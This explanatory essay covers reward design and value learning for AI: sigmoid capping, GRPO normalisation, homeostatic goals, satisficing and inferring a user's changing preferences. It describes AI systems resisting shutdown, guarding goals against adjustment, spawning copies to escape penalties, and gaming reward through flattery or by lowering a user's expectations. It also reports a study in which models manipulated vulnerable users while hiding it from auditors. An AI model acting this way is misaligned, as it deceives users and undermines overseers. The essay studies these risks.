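With the plain score, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. This is reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing what people wanted. Clipping failed even though it limits the reward, perhaps because the limits rose along with the average. The formula in the fourth row is the range normalisation that can lead people to choose a 4 over a 6, but here it did nearly as well as the sigmoid.

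In later tests on four models, Fu and colleagues found that training on plain scores led to reward hacking in three of them, and the win rates of two of those collapsed. Training with the sigmoid remained stable. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, did fine either way. The sigmoid hardly improved the models' peak performance. Its main benefit was that good performance lasted longer, so the developer didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

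Some of that benefit may come from keeping PPO's critic stable rather than from limiting the effect of false high scores. The critic is a second network trained to predict rewards, and very large rewards are harder to predict. The sigmoid helped less with an algorithm that has no critic, which suggests that stability is part of the explanation. Fu and colleagues ran all these tests on their own method.

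### Errors that a cap doesn't fix

Applying a sigmoid to the scores of individual answers never changes their ranking, so a developer who generates 100 answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one will show the same answer with or without the sigmoid.

That choice can get worse as the number of answers grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and wrong answers whose scores each follow a bell curve. Suppose correct answers score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Correct answers usually win, but wrong ones more often get extreme scores. The formula for when the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one is

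n ≈ exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

This gives about 7 answers. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5 instead, it gives about 3,000.

Another remedy is to improve the reward model where its scores are high. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that errors among the highest-scoring answers cause most of the harm, and that a reward model that ranks the best answers correctly is good enough to guide training. This would also help when choosing among 100 answers, and it wouldn't discard real differences in quality.

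Errors in the middle of the range can also do harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if a bad answer gets a mediocre score that is still above the model's current average, training can drift towards that answer and stall there. A ceiling near the top of the range wouldn't prevent this.

A ceiling also cannot correct for behavior that the reward misses. A penalty for lying applies only when someone catches the lie, so in practice it penalizes getting caught. If an undetected lie scores 3 and an honest admission of ignorance scores 1, the sigmoid turns these into 0.95 and 0.73, so the lie still scores higher.

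### Subtracting the average

Training can also make rewards relative without imposing a ceiling. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models to reason, the model gives several answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the average usually leaves the training objective unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation changes it.

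In the simplest method, each answer changes the model by R × ∇log π(y). Here R is the reward, π(y) is the probability of answer y, and ∇log π(y) is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make y more likely. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes the average update by −b times the average of ∇log π(y). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set out the standard proof that this average is zero:

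Σ π(y)∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so no change to the parameters can alter their sum.

Suppose a model gives answer A, which has a reward of 10, or answer B, which has a reward of 8, with equal probability. Its only parameter is the log-odds of A, so training on either answer pushes the model towards that answer by half its reward. In the table, positive numbers are pushes towards A.

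| | No baseline | Baseline of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Push after answer A | +5 | +0.5 |
| Push after answer B | −4 | +0.5 |
| Average push | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Subtracting the baseline turns B's reward of 8 into −1, although B is no worse than before. The average push stays the same, but the two pushes no longer nearly cancel, so the model learns more steadily. Reward minus a baseline has the same form as a prediction error when there is no later reward. A purely relative signal can therefore train an AI towards the same goal as the absolute rewards.

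In GRPO, the baseline for each answer includes that answer's own reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this only shrinks the update, to seven-eighths of its size in a group of eight.

The result holds for the average over all groups, but not over every subset of them. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group, and some algorithms discard it. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that in the remaining groups, correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and gives two answers per prompt, a correct answer in a mixed group gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, although its reward is 0.9 above the model's true average.

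### Dividing by the spread

Suppose an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model solves a given prompt with probability p. The standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). In large groups, GRPO therefore replaces the update that would raise p with

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2·arcsin(√p)]

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts, where p is the model's success rate on a prompt, instead of the average of p. A small gain in p therefore counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt the model solves 5% or 95% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

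This can reverse a choice between two improvements. Suppose one change to the model would raise its success rate on a prompt of medium difficulty from 50% to 55%, and another would raise it on a hard prompt from 5% to 8%.

| Improvement | Gain in success rate | Gain in 2·arcsin(√p) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium prompt, 50% to 55% | 0.05 | 0.100 |
| Hard prompt, 5% to 8% | 0.03 | 0.122 |

The average success rate favours the first change, and GRPO's objective favours the second. Davis and Recht point out that the two objectives would have the same best solution if the model could learn to solve every prompt. They lead to different results when prompts compete for the model's limited capacity, or when training stops early.

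In the models of dopamine, dividing prediction errors by their spread did not change the learned values. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so scaling up the updates from one prompt gives that prompt more influence over how the model responds to all the others.

Liu and colleagues criticise GRPO for this "difficulty bias", and also for dividing each answer's update by the answer's length. Dividing by length lets the model reduce the penalty per word for a wrong answer by writing more. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. In their tests, it made wrong answers much shorter while reasoning performance held up. Because they removed both divisions together and the main change was in length, this is better evidence against dividing by length than against dividing by the standard deviation.

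The practical effect of the difficulty bias is uncertain. Bay and Yearick calculated how much of the training signal would go to very easy and very hard prompts in a set of 215,608 maths problems. With very large groups of answers, dividing by the standard deviation raises that share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, it raised the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in about two thirds of groups, and those groups have no effect on training.

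The extra weight on hard problems might be useful. In the same simulation, success on the hardest quarter of prompts reached 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so improving on one never made another worse. The choice of objective matters most when there is such a trade-off. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the two methods on a real model with a billion parameters. Dr. GRPO did better by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, about as much as the runs differed from each other.

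### When answers share a reward

Subtracting the average also changes the goal if an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. Suppose a developer wants varied answers and gives a bonus to any answer that differs from the others. In a group of two, either both answers earn the bonus or neither does. Subtracting the average therefore cancels the bonus, so the model has no incentive to vary its answers.

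In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO rewards an answer for lowering the rewards of the others in its group. They trained a model to reproduce the spread of human opinion on survey questions, with two answers per question. GRPO made the model settle on the majority opinion, and its error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. When they instead credited each answer with what it added to the whole group's reward, the error fell to 0.08.

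So a baseline is safe only if it doesn't depend on the answer being scored. In the example with A and B, the baseline was 9 whichever answer the model gave. With a variety bonus, an answer that differs from its partner also raises the partner's reward, which raises the average that GRPO subtracts.

### Targets instead of maxima

Some researchers would go further than capping a learned score and build the AI's goals like an animal's need for water or warmth, with a penalty for too much as well as too little. A simple version is

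reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where each wᵢ is the weight on one goal. Suppose an AI runs a greenhouse with targets for temperature and humidity, both with a weight of 1. Missing each target by 2 scores −8, while hitting one exactly and missing the other by 4 scores −16. The AI therefore does better by keeping both roughly right than by perfecting one. For goals with no natural "enough", such as saving money, the same researchers suggest diminishing returns.

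Supporters hope that such an AI would stop once it had done its job, and would have less reason to take over resources or resist correction. However, the squared penalty has a maximum of zero but no minimum. A temperature 30 degrees off target scores −900, and someone who could push the temperature that far could get the AI to neglect almost everything else.

Current training methods may not produce the intended behaviour anyway. In text-only simulations from 2025, language models failed in systematic ways on tasks of this kind and behaved like runaway maximisers. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms also did poorly in simple grid worlds, and early attempts to add imitation learning didn't solve the tasks. Today's models are much more capable and might do better, but writing a target into the reward doesn't guarantee that the AI will learn to respect it.

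### Goals that people can adjust

Another idea is to copy how the body changes what an animal wants. When rats lacked sodium for the first time, they went straight to a lever they had always avoided. If a few simple circuits can redirect a brain without retraining it, perhaps engineers could build an AI whose goals people can adjust just as quickly.

One proposal is for the AI to learn a separate value for each kind of reward and add these values up using weights that people can change. Suppose one door leads to food worth 10 and another to water worth 8. With a weight of 1 on food and 0.5 on water, the doors score 10 and 4. Swapping the weights gives 5 and 8, so the AI immediately chooses the water.

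This works less well for plans with several steps, because the learned values are accurate only if the AI keeps behaving as it did before. Suppose a corridor leads to both doors, and the AI has always turned towards the food. Its learned value for water in that corridor is zero, so when people raise the weight on water, the AI may not enter the corridor at all. Blending the actions themselves can be worse. For example, averaging a left turn and a right turn could send the AI straight ahead, which serves neither goal.

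Adjustable weights are also useful only while people control them. A hungry rat can't easily rewrite the circuits that make it hungry, but a capable AI might be able to edit its own code. An AI that currently wants food also has a reason to stop anyone from lowering the weight on food.

The method also doesn't specify which rewards to include. A greenhouse AI could balance temperature and humidity perfectly and still have no reason to care about the people who work there. Some researchers therefore want to study the innate drives behind human compassion and respect for norms, hoping to find rewards that would make an AI care about people. They argue that AI researchers and neuroscientists have studied how a learner uses rewards far more than what the rewards should be.

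### Satisficing and power

A *satisficing* agent accepts any outcome above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. It can still have reasons to gain power, even though it may seem safer than a maximiser. Having more options makes it easier to find an acceptable outcome, just as it makes it easier to find the best one. Suppose an AI can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which gives it a choice of three. It picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. If we know nothing about which outcomes it likes, it is equally likely to pick any of the four, so there is a three in four chance that it stays on.

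This result concerns goals assigned at random, and developers don't choose goals that way. Even a proponent of the argument can accept that it needn't apply to real systems described as satisficing. But the result does show that aiming for "good enough" doesn't by itself guarantee safety.

An AI with a bounded goal can still try to maximise the probability of achieving it. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 if there are exactly 100 paperclips in a bin tomorrow and 0 otherwise. Once it has put them there, it might be 99.99% sure of success. Guarding the bin could raise this to 99.9999%, and the AI will do so if its objective doesn't penalise guarding.

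A penalty on effort would give the AI a reason to stop when further precautions gained too little, but the AI could get around it by launching a copy of itself without the penalty and letting the copy guard the bin. Supporters of homeostatic goals reply that the AI should count the resources its copy uses, and any harm the copy does, as its own. That would remove the loophole, but only if the developer had included this resource use and harm in the objective and the AI could foresee them.

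The targets also have to be right. If the greenhouse AI has a target of 20 degrees and the owner switches to a crop that needs 25, the AI will cool the greenhouse whenever the weather warms it to 25. If the target can't be reached on a hot day, the AI may run the cooling at full power until evening, unless its objective also includes the electricity bill.

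## Inferring the values of someone who adapts

A greenhouse owner who changes crops can give the AI a new target. An AI that serves a person often has to infer whether the person's goals have changed, but someone who has got used to a loss may give the same answers as someone who no longer cares about it.

Suppose Nora's employer permanently cuts her pay from $60,000 to $50,000. She rated her life 7 out of 10 before the cut. Her rating drops to 5, and two years later it is back at 7. Her AI assistant has to decide whether to keep looking for ways to restore the old pay. At least three accounts fit her ratings:

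- Her preference changed, and she now cares little about the extra $10,000.
- Her feelings adapted, so she feels as good as before but still wants the old pay.
- Her rating scale shifted. She feels worse than before and still wants the old pay, but she now gives a 7 to a less good life.

### Two questions for Nora

To learn from the ratings using Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies the prior probability of each account by the chance of seeing those ratings if the account is true, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and each account gives the sequence 7, 5, 7 a 10% chance. The products are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, which rescale to 20%, 50% and 30%. The assistant has learned nothing about which account is true, and more ratings that all three accounts predict equally well wouldn't help.

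Suppose the employer offers Nora her old pay if she moves to a site that adds 40 minutes to her daily commute. If she no longer cares about the money, she will probably refuse.

The assistant can also check whether Nora's scale has changed. Before the cut, she read a description of an invented person with a bad back and a close family, and rated that life 6. She now rates the same description again. If a 7 now stands for a less good life than it did before, she should rate the description above 6. The chances in this table are assumptions.

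| Account | Accepts the offer | Rates the invented life higher |
|---|---|---|
| Preference changed | 10% | 10% |
| Feelings adapted | 80% | 10% |
| Scale shifted | 80% | 70% |

If Nora's two answers are independent once we know which account is true, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Evidence | Preference changed | Feelings adapted | Scale shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 20% | 50% | 30% |
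| Accepts the offer | 3% | 61% | 36% |
| Refuses the offer | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Accepts, same rating for the invented life | 4% | 80% | 16% |
| Accepts, higher rating | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Refuses, same rating | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Refuses, higher rating | 26% | 14% | 60% |

Accepting the offer nearly rules out a changed preference but leaves the other two accounts in their original ratio of 5 to 3. The answer about the invented life distinguishes between those two, but it doesn't distinguish a changed preference from adapted feelings, so the assistant needs both answers.

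The assistant also needs the right assumptions about how Nora chooses. Suppose the longer journey is as bad for her as losing $6,000, and she gives losses twice the weight of gains. The offer then brings a gain of $10,000 and a loss that counts as $12,000, so she refuses it even though she still wants the old pay. If the assistant allows for this by raising the chance of a refusal under the last two accounts from 20% to 70%, the probability that her preference has changed, given that she refused, is 24% instead of 53%.

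### Wants and biases

More observation wouldn't remove this dependence on assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, which contains what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line because the planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

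This holds even if an AI knows what Nora would do in every possible situation, including how she would answer every question. Her behaviour would fit all of these descriptions:

- She wants nothing, and acts as she does out of pure habit.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

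Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't help here. Any description of Nora's wants and biases has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour alone. The three odd descriptions above are barely more complicated than that. A sensible description needs much more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the odd descriptions. It also can't distinguish a sensible description from one in which all of Nora's wants are reversed and she always fails to get what she wants.

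We dismiss the mirror image because we already assume people mostly try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative assumptions*, and think people must share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational. Value learning is therefore still possible under their result, but an AI has to get some of its assumptions from somewhere other than the behaviour it is trying to explain.

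One possible assumption is that people make good use of limited time and attention. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models based on this assumption, which allow for many known biases without allowing for every conceivable one. Armstrong and Mindermann, however, think it would be extremely hard to derive human biases this way from our ancestors' environments, and point out that doing so would treat what evolution selected for as our own goals.

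### What small errors can do

Any usable assumption about how Nora's preferences produce her behaviour will be slightly wrong. According to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a complete account of this process would answer many of the main questions of psychology and AI. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and whether it works in practice depends on how much error a nearly correct model can introduce into that reward function.

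A small error in an AI's assumptions can greatly distort the values it infers, as Skalse and Abate show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all courses of action in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. If an AI has the person's discount factor even slightly wrong, no standard model of behavior can guarantee that the inferred reward function will be less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance at which the two are largely unrelated. The same is true if the AI is slightly wrong about how actions lead to results.

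The shaping theorem explains why. Adding a bonus of γφ(s′) − φ(s) to someone's reward doesn't change their choices, so an AI can't detect it from behaviour, but this holds only when γ is the person's own discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99, and φ is 1,000 while someone stays in a job and 0 once they leave. The bonus is then −10 for each year they stay and −1,000 when they leave.

| Discount factor | Cost of staying forever | Cost of leaving | Better option |
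|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 500 | 1,000 | Stay |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither |
| 0.995 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Leave |

An AI that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can attribute these costs to someone who doesn't care whether she stays or leaves, because they fit her indifference perfectly. If her discount factor is really 0.98, the AI has inferred a strong preference for staying that she doesn't have. A large enough φ makes this false preference as strong as we like.

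Some errors are harmless, such as misjudging how consistently someone chooses (the β in the model of noisy rationality). This error scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor, so the AI still ranks plans correctly.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also prove that a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But their proof relies on a person who behaves strangely at exactly the actions the AI happened to observe, which is unlikely. Under two further assumptions, they prove that the average squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, so improving the model lowers this limit.

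One of these assumptions is that only one reward function fits the data best. The other concerns how choices respond to rewards. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making chocolate even more rewarding shouldn't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this second assumption, even though it seems safe.

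They then tested the idea with ten people who played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. An AI had to infer the pad's position from their flying. The players didn't allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers replaced the AI's assumption of near-perfect flying with a model of how these people flew, its estimates of the pad's position steadily improved.

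This is encouraging, but the AI had to find only one number. Skalse and Abate also object to Hong and colleagues' measure of error, which is the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 are close by that measure, yet they lead to opposite choices. And in most real cases, many reward functions fit the data equally well.

The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues start from a problem with one right answer. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance, or combining behaviour with other kinds of data, might avoid the worst errors. The assistant did both with Nora, considering only three accounts and asking about an invented life as well as watching her choose.

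The assistant's list of explanations may not include the true one. Perhaps Nora's rating recovered because her first grandchild was born, and she still feels as bad about her pay as she did on the day of the cut. In that case, she would accept the offer and rate the invented life as before, so the assistant would be 80% sure that her feelings about the pay had adapted. It should keep some probability for "none of these" and ask her what else has changed.

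When an AI infers someone's values, being wrong about their biases can do more harm than the biases themselves. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and had an AI infer their rewards. The AI's inferences were much worse when it wrongly assumed the people were noisily rational than when it knew their biases. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off. An AI that assumes they saw both will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them.

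According to Hong and colleagues, Rohin Shah and others proposed in 2019 that an AI could learn the biases from data too, using demonstrations of similar tasks, but they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

### Where neuroscience could help

Some of that prior knowledge could come from the brain. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is even better.

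If Alice were a computer program, we could look inside and see whether the decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. Brain recordings could sometimes show us what a person's decision depended on. Researchers might use them to find out whether Nora refused because she weighed the journey as a loss or because she gave little value to the extra pay.

But this works only if the researchers know what the signals mean. A variable in Alice's program might be called "chance of winning" but track something else, and brain activity has no labels. A dopamine response to news of a pay rise would be especially hard to interpret, since it would depend on whether Nora had expected the news.

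Neuroscience may contribute more by making some planners less plausible. Experiments on learning make it very hard to believe that people systematically seek what they find worst. They also show that people can learn to choose an option worth 4 over one worth 6 if they encountered the 4 alongside something worse, so an AI that sees such a choice has reason to suspect that the person misjudged the options. This evidence is about how people get from wants to actions. Treating a particular brain signal as the want itself would be a further normative assumption, which the recordings can't justify.

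### When lowering expectations pays

So far the assistant has only observed Nora. Once it acts on her behalf, it can also change the evidence. Suppose a developer trains it to maximise her rating of its help, and

rating = quality − expectation

If quality is 6 and she expects 5, her rating is 1. Her rating would rise to 3 if quality rose to 8, or if her expectation fell to 3. A few discouraging remarks about the job market may be enough to lower her expectation that far.

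Adaptation makes the problem worse. If Nora corrects half the gap between quality and expectation each month, a permanent improvement of 2 adds 2 to her rating in the first month, then 1, then 0.5, and so on, for a total of 4. Lowering her expectation once by 2 also adds a total of 4. One discouraging conversation would therefore raise the assistant's ratings as much as a permanent improvement in its help, and the assistant could repeat the conversation the next year.

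The developer could try adding the expectation back to the rating, so that the score equals quality. This works only if the expectation is the one Nora holds when she gives the rating. If she stated it earlier, when it was 5, and the assistant then lowered it to 3, the score would be 3 + 5 = 8 although quality was still 6. If the assistant can influence what she says she expects, it can also raise its score by getting her to overstate her expectation.

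Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the general case, in which a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. A developer then has to decide which of the person's standards count: those they have now, those they have at each moment, or those they end up with.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and scores it −100, but it changes him so that he scores each later exposure +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as they happen makes him a conspiracy theorist. Using only his initial standards avoids this if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer, the AI will keep trying to make him one even after he has changed his mind.

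The choice of standards would also matter for Nora. Suppose her assistant has four plans, and wouldn't change her present standards unless it tried to persuade her.

| Plan | Score by her present standards | Score by the standards she would have if persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Help her argue for her old pay | 6 | −2 |
| Persuade her that she is well paid | −4 | 8 |
| Tell her about better-paid jobs | 2 | 1 |
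| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The assistant helps her argue if it goes by her present standards, but persuades her if it goes by the standards she ends up with, because she will then give the result an 8. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles the second case, since annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

They compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages influence people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious. Optimizing only for the next moment doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait works immediately and people lose trust later. They propose allowing only plans that no version of the person would consider worse than having no AI at all. In Nora's case, the AI could then either tell her about better-paid jobs or do nothing. In many of their examples, doing nothing is the only plan allowed.

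That is a serious drawback for an assistant meant to change someone, such as a tutor. But the rule excludes the worst case here, since Nora's present self would object to being talked into lower hopes.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) demonstrates this risk in experiments with simulated users. Language models trained on the users' feedback reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved well with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who read the conversations of 50 random users would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

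More recent work treats such influence as the central problem. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form their preferences partly by interacting with technology, so developers should limit how an AI changes preferences and check that people endorse the changes on reflection. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this problem from one user to populations whose values change over time.

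### Advice for designers

An assistant that learns Nora's values should store each of her answers with what she was earning at the time, what she expected to earn and what she had just been comparing her pay with. Otherwise, it can't tell whether her answers changed because her values did or because her circumstances did. Dandekar and colleagues' driving experiment, in which a video of a crash seemed to make people favour caution, gives a similar reason to record what annotators expect of an AI.

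The assistant should also ask about the same trade from more than one starting point. Nora refused to add 40 minutes to her day for $10,000. The assistant could ask whether, if she already had the higher pay and the longer journey, she would give up the $10,000 to be rid of the journey. As before, the journey is as bad as losing $6,000, and losses count double.

| What the extra $10,000 is worth to her | Takes the pay and the journey? | Gives both up? |
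|---|---|---|
| 10 (she still wants it) | No: 10 − 12 = −2 | No: 6 − 20 = −14 |
| 2 (her preference changed) | No: 2 − 12 = −10 | Yes: 6 − 4 = 2 |

The reversed question can distinguish between two accounts that both fit her first refusal. But she has to imagine the situation, so a real choice between two jobs would be better evidence.

The assistant should keep separate records of Nora's feelings and her choices. If it combines them in one score, it can't tell whether a contented Nora still wants her old pay or has stopped caring about it. How much each record should count depends on what she wants help with. Her feelings are the goal if she wants help with low mood, but not if she wants help with a pay claim.

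Where the records disagree, the assistant can tell Nora what it has noticed, give her the facts about pay elsewhere, and ask what she thinks a few days later. Her considered answer deserves more weight than a quick one, but asking can affect it. Kanwal and Tran point out that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the wording of the options changes the result. The assistant should therefore vary the wording and check whether her answer lasts.

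Before release, developers can test all this on simulated people who change in different ways. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) built three models of such people for recommendation systems. Suppose a system keeps showing sport to someone who dislikes it. If she grows to like whatever she sees often, she comes to enjoy sport. If she responds to surprise, her liking grows only when the sport is better than she expected. If she adapts, her liking returns to its old level whatever she sees. A system that does well with one of these people may do badly with another, and the researchers show that counting clicks can fail to reveal this.

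Finally, the assistant should consider several accounts of what Nora values and favour actions that do well under all of them. For example, telling her about a better-paid job takes only a minute of her time, even if she no longer cares about pay, and could be worth thousands to her if she still does.

But uncertainty alone isn't enough to protect Nora. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI may override someone's preferences on the small chance that the new preferences are the real ones, if the new ones are easy enough to satisfy. Suppose the assistant could talk Nora into being content, and it gives a 1% chance that this contentment is what she really wants. If persuading her would mean a gain of 1,000 if it is and a loss of 5 if it isn't, the expected value is 10 − 4.95, or about 5. Capping the gain at 100 makes the expected value 1 − 4.95, or about −4, so the assistant would no longer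 try to persuade her.

### The case for going beyond preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would say that this advice still gives preferences too large a role. They think people build preferences out of reasons and values, and sometimes have no settled way to trade one value against another. Nora may be unable to say whether $10,000 is better or worse than the evenings she would lose by earning it. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra $100 would make her prefer the money. If she still can't say, no single pair of scores describes her, and an AI that assigns them invents a preference.

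"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" also argues that matching a person's preferences is not a clear goal when those preferences change or conflict. It proposes that an AI assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good human adviser wouldn't lower a client's hopes to get a better review, and wouldn't need to know which account of Nora is true to see that doing so is wrong. A rule against this would protect Nora even when the assistant's model of her is mistaken.

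This is a strong argument for putting some limits on an assistant before it has learned anything about its user, but the assistant still needs to learn. Even the best adviser has to find out whether Nora wants her old pay back, and people who negotiate the standards will disagree about how hard an assistant should push someone who seems to have settled for less.
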